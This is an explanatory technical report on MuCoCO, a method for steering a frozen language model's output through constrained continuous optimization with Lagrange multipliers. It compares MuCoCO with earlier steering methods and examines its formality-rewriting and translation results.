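# MuCoCO: Controlled Text Generation as Constrained Continuous Optimization

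## Ways to steer a language model's output before MuCoCO

MuCoCO is an algorithm for controlling what a language model writes without retraining the model. It searches for a whole sentence to which the model assigns a high probability and that stays within limits set by the user, such as how formal the sentence is or how closely it keeps the meaning of a source text. Sachin Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University, Eric Malmi and Aliaksei Severyn of Google Research, and Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington presented it in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

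### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

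$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so sampling will sometimes return a wrong answer where greedy decoding would not. However, greedy decoding tends to repeat phrases. Beam search, the usual choice in machine translation, keeps several of the best partial sentences at each step and returns the best finished one. It only approximates a full search, which is infeasible because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. All three procedures are autoregressive,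 meaning that they write from left to right and each choice depends on the ones before it.

A common measure of fluency is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model (often a larger one than the model that wrote it):

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the measuring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 25 equally likely tokens. Very high values usually indicate disfluent text, but low values are weaker evidence of quality. In one experiment in *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets had an average perplexity of 333.8, compared with 44.3 for lines by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In another, text from a retrained model that kept repeating itself had a perplexity of 24.9, lower than the 37.1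 for text from the original model.

### The problem in 2021

A user may need formal English from a French-to-English translation model that was trained without style labels. One could sample translations until one is formal, but that wastes most of the computation if formal outputs are rare. One could also translate first and then have a second model rewrite the English in a formal style. Yang and Klein tried this on transcripts of informal Spanish conversations. Rewriting raised the translations' average probability of being formal, as scored by a classifier, from 0.45 to 0.96. But it also lost much of what the speakers meant, and BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations, fell from 17.0 to 7.9.

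The popular approach was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on text that has the wanted property. A fine-tuned model also picks up whatever else is typical of that text. For example, in *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on film reviews to control whether its tone was positive or negative, and it tended to turn unrelated prompts into film reviews.

CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues built at Salesforce, took the idea further and was trained for control from the start. It had 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 55 control codes, labels placed in front of the training texts to mark their source or kind. After training, a user could write a code before the prompt. With the code "Horror", the words "A knife" led into a scene with screaming and a spider; with "Reviews", they led into a customer's praise of a kitchen tool.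 The labels took little work to produce, since most came from information that already accompanied the text, such as its web address or the star rating of a review. But training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialized processors, with 140 gigabytes of text. The list of codes was fixed, so controlling a new property required more training.

Labelled data was even scarcer for combinations of attributes. Two author age groups, two levels of formality and five star ratings give twenty combinations, and a model trained on labelled examples needs some of each, including formal two-star reviews by people over thirty. Kumar and colleagues cited this shortage as one reason to leave the model's weights unchanged.

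### Steering a frozen model token by token

By 2021, several methods could control a language model's output without changing its weights. Most relied on an attribute classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to have a given property.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), known as PPLM, steered a language model by changing its activations, the intermediate results that it stores as it processes a text and uses for later predictions. Before each new token, PPLM used a classifier to estimate from these activations how likely the text was to have the desired attribute. It then computed the gradient, the direction in which to shift the activations to raise this likelihood, and took between 3 and 10 small steps in that direction. The model then computed probabilities for the next token from the shifted activations. The classifier could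 be as simple as a list of words on a topic or a single layer with about a thousand parameters. Without further constraints, the shifts soon led to unnatural text that the classifier still scored as having the attribute. PPLM therefore added a penalty for straying from the model's original probabilities, and mixed the original and shifted probabilities before drawing a token.

The extra passes through a large model made PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.060 seconds for GPT-2 alone and 0.095 seconds with their own method, GeDi. GeDi uses no gradients and instead multiplies the large model's probability for each candidate token by a classifier's probability that the token fits the wanted attribute. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate, thousands of times per step. GeDi scores all the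 candidates with two runs of a small language model with control codes, one under the wanted code and one under its opposite. A token that is more probable under the wanted code is evidence for the attribute, and GeDi uses Bayes' rule to convert the token's probabilities under the two codes into a probability of the attribute.

Yang and Klein's FUDGE also reweighted the next token, with a classifier trained to look ahead:

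$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x_{1:i})\; P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Here $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text so far, $x_i$ is a candidate for the next token and $a$ is the attribute. The last factor is the frozen model's probability for the candidate. The factor before it is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if it continues from this candidate. The sign $\propto$ means the products still have to be rescaled to sum to one. For example, after "Do you" the model might give "want" a probability of 0.40 and "prefer" 0.10, while the classifier puts the chance of a formal sentence at 0.2 after "want" and 0.9 after "prefer". The products are 0.08 and 0.09, so "prefer" becomes slightly more likely than "want".

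To train such a classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the whole. To control several attributes at once, FUDGE adds the logarithms of their probabilities to the model's scores, which assumes that the attributes are independent given the text. In a test on completing rhymed couplets, FUDGE combined classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence. It met all three constraints in 44% of cases, against 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. On the Spanish conversations, average formality rose modestly, from 0.45 to 0.51, often only because punctuation or capitals were corrected. BLEU also rose, from 17.0 to 18.0, so the meaning had not suffered. Yang and Klein acknowledged that FUDGE could not guarantee the attribute in every output.

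DExperts, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two more language models. An "expert" was fine-tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text, and the difference between their scores corrected the scores of the frozen model:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ are the frozen model's scores for the next token, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the scores of the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the control. The method needed only the model's output scores, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 through an API that returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

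They also compared the methods on one task, keeping GPT-2 from writing toxic text. Each method continued each harmless prompt 25 times, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
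| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts (large) | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

PPLM was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 prompts, compared with 10,000 for the others. The other two methods took three to four times as long as GPT-2 alone, which was fast enough for most applications. DExperts' text had only slightly higher perplexity than GPT-2's, and human raters found it just as fluent. MuCoCO did not improve on its predecessors' fluency. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) later compared continuations of short prompts by PPLM, GeDi and MuCoCO, and MuCoCO's had by far the highest perplexity.

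### Why Kumar and colleagues wanted something else

Kumar and colleagues objected that these methods have to score a sentence before it is complete. This does no harm for properties such as metre and rhyme, which a program can guarantee by never choosing a word that breaks them, as Yang and Klein pointed out, but no such word-by-word check exists for formality. Fidelity to a source is harder still. One can measure how close an English translation is in meaning to its French original by turning both sentences into vectors and comparing them, but the result means little when the English so far reads "I would". Similarity is also a matter of degree, whereas the classifiers above sort text into categories such as formal or informal. A user of FUDGE had no direct way to require similarity above a chosen value.

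The objection is more convincing for similarity than for formality. FUDGE's classifier predicts whether the finished sentence will have a property such as formality, though the prediction can be wrong. But in French-English translation, FUDGE's reweighting formula has no term for whether the translation keeps the meaning of the French, and leaves that to the translation model's own probabilities. Kumar and colleagues also described left-to-right methods as typically limited to one attribute, though FUDGE controlled three when generating couplets.

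### Decoding as continuous optimization

Two earlier papers described a way to work on all the tokens of a sentence at once. *Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Haffari and Cohn, 2017) was motivated by two limitations of left-to-right decoders. They cannot use the words to the right of the one they are choosing, and they cannot easily combine a model that translates from left to right with one that works from right to left, because the two models generate words in opposite orders.

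They replaced each token of the translation with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which this report calls a soft token. A soft token might be 70% "hotel", 20% "inn" and a little of everything else. The model received the average of the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside it), weighted by these probabilities. Probabilities, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so they could be optimized with gradient descent. This method computes how a small change in each probability would affect the model's score for the sentence, adjusts all the probabilities in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. At the end, the most probable token in each position becomes the output.

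The gains over ordinary decoding were small. From Chinese to English, BLEU rose from 38.02 with beam search to 38.38, and adding a right-to-left model, which beam search could not handle, raised it to 39.13. In some other tests, BLEU fell slightly. Results were poor when Hoang and colleagues began with all tokens equally probable, so they started from the output of greedy or beam search and used the method to refine that translation.

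*Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to a frozen GPT-2. Its algorithm, DeLorean, wrote the missing event between two sentences of a story. In one example, Ray makes his daughter a swing in the first sentence and runs to her to make sure she is okay in the second. A left-to-right model can continue the first sentence but cannot steer toward the second. DeLorean kept a list of adjustable scores for each missing token and alternated two passes. The backward pass used gradients to change the scores so that the later sentence became more probable, and the forward pass recomputed them from left to right to keep the text fluent. A weighted average of the two gave the scores for the next round. Human judges rated how well the explanations fitted both sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. DeLorean scored 0.297, compared with 0.236 for the best alternative without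 task-specific training, 0.314 for a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, and 0.783 for explanations written by people.

Kumar and colleagues credited both papers for the idea of optimizing a soft version of the text, but rejected the way such methods balanced their goals. Hoang and colleagues gave the left-to-right and right-to-left models a weight of one half each, and DeLorean mixed its two passes in a fixed proportion. Kumar and colleagues argued that fixed weights can favor one goal and leave the other unmet.

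## How the 2021 algorithm works

To avoid fixed weights, Kumar and colleagues pursued only one goal directly and gave each of the others a threshold. MuCoCO looks for the text that the frozen model finds most probable among those that stay within all the thresholds:

$$\min_{y}\; -\log P(y \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x,y) \le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every constraint } i$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a French sentence, and $y$ is the output. $-\log P(y \mid x)$ shrinks as the output becomes more probable, so minimizing it means looking for the most probable output. Each function $f_i$ measures how far the output is from having some property, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the highest value of $f_i$ the user accepts. For formality, $f_i$ is $-\log p$, where $p$ is a classifier's probability that the output is formal. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold at $-\log 0.5$, so an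 output passes when its probability of being formal is at least 0.5. Other constraints, such as similarity of meaning, compare the output with the input. The experiments combined up to six constraints.

A threshold is easier to choose than a weight because it refers to the property itself. A user can infer little from a weight of 0.3 on formality about how formal the result will be. But a threshold is only as informative as the classifier it applies to, and Kumar and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities from most neural classifiers are poor guides to how likely a label is to be right. They therefore used 0.5, the point at which a two-way classifier's predicted label changes.

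### Why a fixed weighted sum fails

The usual way to pursue several goals is to express each as a loss (a number to be made small), multiply each loss by a weight and minimize the total. Finding good weights takes many trial runs, partly because the losses have different scales. Raising a text's probability of being formal from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the formality loss by 3.9, whereas sentence similarity usually lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, similarity can have almost no effect on the search.

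Better weights do not always help. Suppose a model can produce three translations, with these invented losses:

| Translation | Loss for low probability | Loss for informality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1 |

With weights of one half each, A and C both score 5 and B scores 6. Moving weight from one loss to the other lowers the score of either A or C and leaves B at 6, so no choice of weights selects B. Yet B is a sensible compromise, and neither A nor C beats it on both losses. A threshold of 7 on informality would select B, because it excludes A and B is more probable than C.

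All three translations lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot improve on one goal without losing on another. The hollow around B makes this front non-convex, and weighted sums miss the options in the hollow. Kumar and colleagues stated that the front is non-convex in their case because neural networks compute all the losses. Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova were more cautious in the blog post *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2020), which Kumar and colleagues cited. They wrote that the shape of the front is generally unknown, which is already a good reason to prefer a method that works for any shape.

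Kumar and colleagues illustrated the problem with one translation that had to stay close in meaning to its source. They ran 100 steps of gradient descent with several weightings of the two losses and plotted both. Each weighting favored one loss, and the other did not fall.

### Multipliers that change during the search

MuCoCO combines the goal and the constraints in a single expression called a Lagrangian:

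$$\mathcal{L}(y,\lambda) = -\log P(y \mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(x,y) - \varepsilon_i\big)$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight that sets how much breaking constraint $i$ counts. With fixed multipliers, this would be another weighted sum. A textbook approach, called solving the dual, first computes the best multipliers and then keeps them fixed while minimizing over the text. This fails on a non-convex front for the same reason as before, and the search may ignore a constraint altogether.

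Kumar and colleagues instead updated the text and the multipliers together at every step:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta_1 \nabla_y \mathcal{L}, \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_2\,(f_i(x,y) - \varepsilon_i)\big)$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. Each step changes the text to lower the Lagrangian and the multipliers to raise it. While the text breaks a constraint, $f_i - \varepsilon_i$ is positive and the multiplier grows, so the same violation adds more to the Lagrangian at every step. Once the text meets the constraint, the multiplier shrinks. If it reaches zero, the constraint no longer affects the search, and when all the multipliers are zero, the search depends only on the model's probability. The multiplier stops at zero because, if it were negative, breaking the constraint would lower the Lagrangian.

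The technique comes from *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1987), which dealt with neural networks that solve problems such as finding a short tour through many cities. A popular method at the time added a fixed penalty for every violation. Weak penalties left some constraints unmet, and strong ones trapped the search in a poor solution. A multiplier, by contrast, can grow for as long as the violation lasts. Platt and Barr also explained why multipliers must follow the gradient upwards. If they followed it downwards like the other variables, the search could lower the total forever by pushing them towards infinity, without ever meeting the constraints.

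The drawback is that the text oscillates around the threshold. A multiplier that has grown during a long violation is still large when the text meets the constraint, and it takes several steps to shrink. Meanwhile, it keeps pushing the text further inside the threshold, lowering the text's probability under the model. When the multiplier reaches zero, the search optimizes only probability, so the text drifts back across the threshold and the cycle repeats.

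Platt and Barr cured this by adding a mild version of the old penalty, which acts like friction on a swinging weight. In MuCoCO, the damping changes the weight that each constraint has when the text moves:

$$w_i = \lambda_i + d\,\big(f_i(x,y) - \varepsilon_i\big)$$

The constant $d$ sets the strength of the damping, and Kumar and colleagues used $d = 1$. With damping, a violation raises the constraint's weight immediately, before the multiplier has had time to grow. The weight drops as soon as the text meets the constraint, while the multiplier is still falling. The multipliers follow the same update as before. Kumar and colleagues wrote the damping in the same form as Degrave and Korshunova, who had implemented the 1987 method in modern code.

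In one of Platt and Barr's tests, which recovered patterns of on and off values from noisy signals, the undamped method oscillated without settling. Any damping strength from 0.02 to 2.0 stopped the oscillation. In Kumar and colleagues' translation example, both losses fluctuated without damping and fell much more smoothly with it. They added that $d$ affects only how fast the search converges, not the final text. That can only hold if the search runs until it settles. MuCoCO stops after 100 steps, so a slower search may well return a different text.

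### Moving through the space of texts

MuCoCO represents the text with the soft tokens of Hoang and colleagues. For a 20-token sentence and a 50,000-token vocabulary, it adjusts a million probabilities, so it is slow and uses a lot of memory. All tokens start out equally probable, although Hoang and colleagues had gotten poor results from that starting point.

In early experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that feeding soft tokens directly to the models, as Hoang and colleagues had done, made the search converge slowly. They therefore used a device called a straight-through estimator. At every step, the program takes the most probable token in each position and passes this ordinary text to the language model and the classifiers, which compute the losses. Picking the top token has no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged. The program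 therefore skips that operation when it computes gradients and applies them to the soft tokens directly. In symbols, the models receive

$$\hat{y}_k = \text{onehot}(\arg\max \tilde{y}_k) - \text{sg}(\tilde{y}_k) + \tilde{y}_k$$

where $\tilde{y}_k$ is the soft token at position $k$, "onehot" puts all the probability on one token, and "sg" tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant. The last two terms cancel when the models read the text, which leaves the top token. Only the final term matters for the gradient.

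The resulting gradients are approximate, but every loss is computed on an actual sequence of words. Hoang and colleagues' method instead scores a blend of words, and replacing each soft token with its top word at the end can change the scores.

The soft tokens must also remain valid probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts something from each number, which can make a probability negative or leave a total other than one. MuCoCO uses exponentiated gradient descent, which Hoang and colleagues had also used. It multiplies each probability by a positive factor and then rescales:

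$$\tilde{y}_k(w) \;\propto\; \tilde{y}_k(w)\,\exp\!\Big(-\eta_1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{y}_k(w)}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{y}_k(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $k$. A token gains probability when its gradient is negative, meaning that raising its probability would lower the Lagrangian.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The vocabulary has three tokens, "hey", "hello" and "hi", and the output is one token long. The only constraint is formality, with a threshold of 0.693. The step sizes, 50 for the text and 2.0 for the multiplier, come from the 2021 experiments.

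At the start, each token has a probability of one third. Suppose the program breaks the tie by choosing "hey", and the classifier gives "hey" a 0.2 probability of being formal. The formality loss is then $-\log 0.2 = 1.609$, which exceeds the threshold by 0.916. The multiplier is still 0, but damping gives the constraint a weight of 0.916.

Suppose the gradients for "hey", "hello" and "hi" are 0.02, −0.01 and 0. The update multiplies the probability of "hey" by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and that of "hello" by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and leaves that of "hi" unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33, so the text is now "hello". In the same step, the multiplier rises from 0 to $2.0 \times 0.916 = 1.83$.

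If the classifier gives "hello" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223, which is 0.470 below the threshold. The multiplier falls by 0.94 to 0.89. If the text stays at "hello", the next step would take the multiplier below zero, so the algorithm sets it to zero.

| Step | Text | Probability of being formal | Loss minus threshold | Multiplier at the start | Damped weight | Multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
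| 1 | hey | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| 2 | hello | 0.8 | −0.470 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| 3 | hello | 0.8 | −0.470 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0 |

In a fourth step, the damping formula as written would give a weight of −0.47 and push the text towards informality. This push would be far stronger early in a real search, when the formality threshold is 10 and a text with a loss of 1.609 would get a weight of about −8.4. But Kumar and colleagues described the early steps as a phase in which only the model's probability is active. The formula fits that description only if the program sets negative weights to zero, so anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to add this rule.

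### Tightening the thresholds gradually

Classifiers are trained on ordinary sentences and can make confident but meaningless predictions on strange ones. Gradient descent is good at finding these strange sentences, and other researchers had used it to attack classifiers deliberately. In Kumar and colleagues' early experiments, the search quickly found disfluent sentences that met the constraints. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) later reported the same weakness in a related method, where, without a safeguard, most of the texts that scored best were garbled.

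MuCoCO begins with thresholds so loose that any text meets them. For the first 40 steps, the search optimizes only for text with high probability under the model. The thresholds then tighten linearly until step 80 and stay at their final values for the last 20 steps. By the time the constraints take effect, the search should be near a fluent sentence and need only modify it.

These were the thresholds for rewriting informal English in a formal style:

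| Constraint | Starting threshold | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, as $-\log p$ | 10.0 | 0.693 |
| Similarity of meaning (USIM) | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The formality threshold is on a logarithmic scale, so most of the tightening comes late. At step 70, three quarters of the way through, a text still needs only a 5% probability of being formal to pass. The requirement then rises to 50% within ten steps.

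The 0.15 threshold in the USIM row seems to apply to a distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors, so a rewrite would need a similarity of at least 0.85. Kumar and colleagues defined USIM as the cosine similarity itself, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and required it to be at most 0.15. Taken literally, this would require a rewrite that has little to do with the original. The distance can never exceed 2, which matches the starting threshold, and the similarities reported in the results were high, between 0.75 and 0.86. The cross-lingual version for translation has the same problem, and its threshold of 0.2 presumably means a similarity of at least 0.8.

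Word Mover's Distance measures how far the words of one sentence have to move to become the words of another, with similar words close together. Kumar and colleagues added it because sentence vectors can overlook missing or repeated words. They set the thresholds for both USIM and Word Mover's Distance at the average values in a development set, which is data held back for tuning. Unless all the values are equal, some fall on the wrong side of the average, so some pairs in that set would have failed the test themselves.

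### Choosing the output

A soft-token search requires the length of the text to be fixed in advance. MuCoCO first generates an output by greedy decoding and counts its tokens. It then runs a separate search for each length from five tokens shorter to five tokens longer. Each of the eleven searches takes 100 steps, so one sentence requires 1,100 rounds of gradient computation.

Each search passes through many texts, and the last is not necessarily the best, so the program considers all of them. It discards those that break a constraint and keeps the most probable of the rest. It then uses the same rule to choose among the texts kept from the eleven lengths.

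If no candidate meets every constraint, MuCoCO returns the most probable one, however many constraints it breaks. It could therefore return an output that meets none of three constraints instead of a slightly less probable one that meets two. In an earlier version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues, the algorithm selected the text that met the most constraints within each search, but it still chose among the lengths by probability alone when none of them met every constraint.

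### What a constraint has to provide

Every constraint must be differentiable, meaning that the program can compute how a small change in the soft tokens would affect it. A neural classifier meets this requirement, but a spelling checker that only outputs "correct" or "incorrect" does not, because its output doesn't indicate how to adjust the tokens. Word Mover's Distance is a borderline case because computing it requires solving a separate problem of matching words in one sentence to words in the other. Kumar and colleagues solved this matching problem at each step, then treated the matches as fixed while they computed the gradient.

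Gradients also have to pass through the language model, so MuCoCO needs access to the model's weights even though it never changes them. An API that returns only token probabilities is not enough, although it was for DExperts.

All the models must also share one vocabulary, because a classifier with a different vocabulary cannot process the soft tokens. The French-English translation model and GPT-2, on which the classifiers were based, had different vocabularies. Kumar and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-2's input embedding table with the translation model's and trained the classifiers with it. This requirement weakens the claim that users can combine a language model with any differentiable constraint. The language model needs no changes, but an existing formality classifier may need retraining to work with it.

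### Why the output may still break a constraint

The search aims to meet every threshold but is not guaranteed to do so. The Lagrangian has many local minima, points from which every small step raises its value, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that the search can get stuck in one where the text breaks a constraint. Platt and Barr proved that their undamped method always converges when the goal is quadratic and the constraints are piecewise linear, but losses computed by neural networks do not have these forms. For the damped method, which MuCoCO adapts, they proved convergence only for searches that start close enough to a solution, whereas MuCoCO starts from uniform probabilities. Both proofs also assumed continuous movement with exact gradients, but MuCoCO takes 100 sizeable steps with approximate ones.

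The results suggest that such failures happened. When Kumar and colleagues used the USIM constraint, the rewrites' similarity to the original averaged 0.78 or 0.79. If the threshold was 0.85, at least some of the rewrites missed it.

Sometimes no text can satisfy every constraint. Kumar and colleagues avoided turning one-star reviews into five-star reviews because this changes the meaning, so a text that met the sentiment constraint would break the similarity constraint. When constraints conflict, Platt and Barr's method settles on a compromise while the multipliers grow without limit. In a 2022 test of MuCoCO's successor, Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a word typical of negative text, or the reverse, and the search failed about 90% of the time.

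## What the experiments of 2021 and 2022 showed

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoCO on rewriting informal English in a formal style and on translating informal French into formal English. Both tasks require the output to keep the meaning of the source, so a method can fail by leaving the style unchanged or by changing the meaning. The only other steering method they tested was FUDGE. They left out PPLM because Yang and Klein had already found that FUDGE far outperformed it, and they did not compare MuCoCO with GeDi or DExperts.

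### Rewriting informal English

The frozen model came from STRAP, a rewriting system that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer published in 2020. In STRAP, a first model paraphrases the informal sentence, which removes much of its style, and a second model turns the paraphrase into formal English. Kumar and colleagues built the second model by fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on about 50,000 formal sentences, and MuCoCO replaced only its decoding procedure. The second model never receives the original sentence, so it has no access to content the paraphrase left out. MuCoCO's similarity constraints compare the output with the original, so the search may restore that content.

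The test set had 1,312 informal sentences. One classifier estimated how many of the outputs were grammatical, and another estimated how many were formal. Two scores measured similarity of meaning to the original: USIM, which MuCoCO also used as a constraint, and WSIM, which came from a separate model trained on paraphrases. The last column gives the WSIM similarity between the outputs and formal versions written by people.

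| Method | Constraints | Fluent | Formal | USIM | WSIM | WSIM to human versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP, greedy decoding | none | 91% | 78% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| FUDGE | formality | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MuCoCO | formality | 89% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MuCoCO | USIM | 92% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| MuCoCO | USIM, Word Mover's Distance | 92% | 87% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
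| MuCoCO | all three | 93% | 92% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With only the formality constraint, MuCoCO's output was more formal than FUDGE's but less similar in meaning to the original. Adding the two similarity constraints lowered formality by one point and raised similarity to FUDGE's level or slightly above it. The best evidence for MuCoCO in the 2021 paper is that it made about 90 more of the 1,312 sentences formal than FUDGE did, at the same WSIM.

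In the table, using all the constraints together gave the largest gain only in fluency, although Kumar and colleagues wrote that this combination gave the largest gains in general. Formality was highest with the formality constraint alone, and WSIM was highest with only the two similarity constraints. The full set is a good compromise between formality and WSIM.

The paper does not explain why the similarity constraints raised formality from 78% to 85% or 87%, as much as FUDGE did, although they do not reward formal language. If anything, staying close to an informal sentence should have made the output less formal. Some of the gain may come from the search, which tries eleven lengths where greedy decoding produces one. Kumar and colleagues did not run the search without constraints, citing Hoang and colleagues' finding that such a search performs about as well as ordinary decoding. It is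 therefore unclear how much of the improvement over STRAP comes from the constraints.

The scoring also favored MuCoCO somewhat. The classifier that measured formality was a different model from the one MuCoCO used as a constraint, but both were trained on the same corpus. Text that exploits quirks of the constraint classifier may therefore also score well on the other.

An example in the appendix shows both a benefit and a drawback of the constraints. The input was "chill out sweetie everything will be fine eventually", and the paraphrase dropped the last word. FUDGE returned "Calm down sweetheart, everything will be alright." With all three constraints, MuCoCO returned "Calm down sweetheart, everything will eventually proceed to be good." This restored "eventually", but FUDGE's sentence is better English.

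### Translating into formal English

The translation test used 1,360 pairs of French and English subtitles. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs whose beam-search translation was labelled informal by a classifier. Beam search therefore scored 0% for formality by design, and almost any other decoder would have scored higher. MuCoCO scored 4% without a formality constraint, so 4% is a fairer baseline than 0%.

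BERTScore, in the table below, uses embeddings to compare a translation with a human one, so it penalizes rewording less than BLEU does. XSIM, the cross-lingual version of USIM, compares the translation with the French source.

| Method | Constraints | Formal | BLEU | BERTScore | XSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | none | 0% | 42.1 | 0.932 | 0.85 |
| MuCoCO | XSIM | 4% | 42.7 | 0.939 | 0.88 |
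| FUDGE | formality | 6% | 39.2 | 0.922 | 0.83 |
| MuCoCO | formality | 30% | 37.5 | 0.913 | 0.83 |
| MuCoCO | formality, XSIM | 23% | 39.8 | 0.935 | 0.86 |

FUDGE barely raised formality above 4%. MuCoCO with both constraints beat it on all four measures, but at least 70% of the translations stayed informal in every setting, even with the formality constraint. Either the search often ended without meeting the constraint, or the classifier used in the search disagreed with the one used for scoring; the averages are consistent with both.

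Kumar and colleagues attributed the lower BLEU scores to rewording. Changing "gonna" to "going to" reduces the overlap with an informal human translation without changing the meaning. BERTScore supports this explanation for the combined setting, which scored slightly higher than beam search. But the formality constraint alone had the lowest BERTScore in the table, so it probably did lose meaning. One French sentence means "But my blood didn't match". The formality constraint alone produced "But my blood was not correct", while both constraints together produced "But my blood did not match". The combined setting also made mistakes, such as "We are going take the air route."

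Two annotators with a very good command of French and English then compared MuCoCO's translations, made with both constraints, with those of beam search for 100 sentences. They had four possible answers:

- only the first translation is both faithful and formal
- only the second is
- both are
- neither is, because each is unfaithful, informal or both

The annotators agreed on 79 pairs. Kumar and colleagues reported that the annotators preferred MuCoCO's translation in 37% of these and beam search's in 18%, and found the two equally good in 21%. The remaining 24% are presumably the pairs for which both annotators chose the fourth answer. But no whole number of pairs out of 79 rounds to 21%, so the figures may instead be counts out of all 100 pairs, in which case only three pairs received the fourth answer.

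MuCoCO had an advantage because the test set contained only sentences whose beam search translations the classifier had labeled informal. Yet the annotators accepted beam search's translation as faithful and formal in at least 39% of the pairs on which they agreed. The annotators and the classifier evidently used different thresholds for formality, and the formality percentages in the table are based on the classifier's. The annotators did not see FUDGE's translations, so their answers don't show whether MuCoCO was better than other steering methods.

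### More constraints and tighter thresholds

Kumar and colleagues presented the freedom to add any number of constraints as one of MuCoCO's main advantages and mentioned up to six per task, but they measured results with at most three at once. They showed larger combinations only in examples of MuCoCO rewriting sentences from Yelp reviews. The constraints in these examples were the two similarity measures and three classifiers, for formality, star rating and whether the author was under or over thirty. Kumar and colleagues gave no success rates for this task because it had no established benchmark and too many possible combinations.

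The examples are uneven in how well they preserve meaning. One set starts with an informal four-star sentence by a younger author: "one big plus: the coffee is always fantastic." The formal five-star version for an older author was "the coffee is brewed to excellence." The informal four-star version for an older author was "the espresso is usually enjoyed", which changes coffee to espresso and "always" to "usually".

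Another limit is that a rewrite can satisfy every classifier and still lack the attributes the user wanted, because the classifiers make mistakes. On test data, their accuracy was about 80% for age (where guessing would achieve 50%), 92% for formality and 75% for the five star ratings. If their errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 55% of texts.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the thresholds for the sentence "My dad looks like Paul Newman, and my ex looked like king kong." STRAP's paraphrase compared the ex to a king instead of King Kong. At the usual thresholds, MuCoCO restored the meaning with "looks similar to King Kong". When they raised the required probability of formality from 0.5 to 0.9, the output changed to "possesses the qualities of King Kong approximately". With a required probability of 0.7 and a stricter limit on similarity, the output contained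 "my ex appears like King King Kong".

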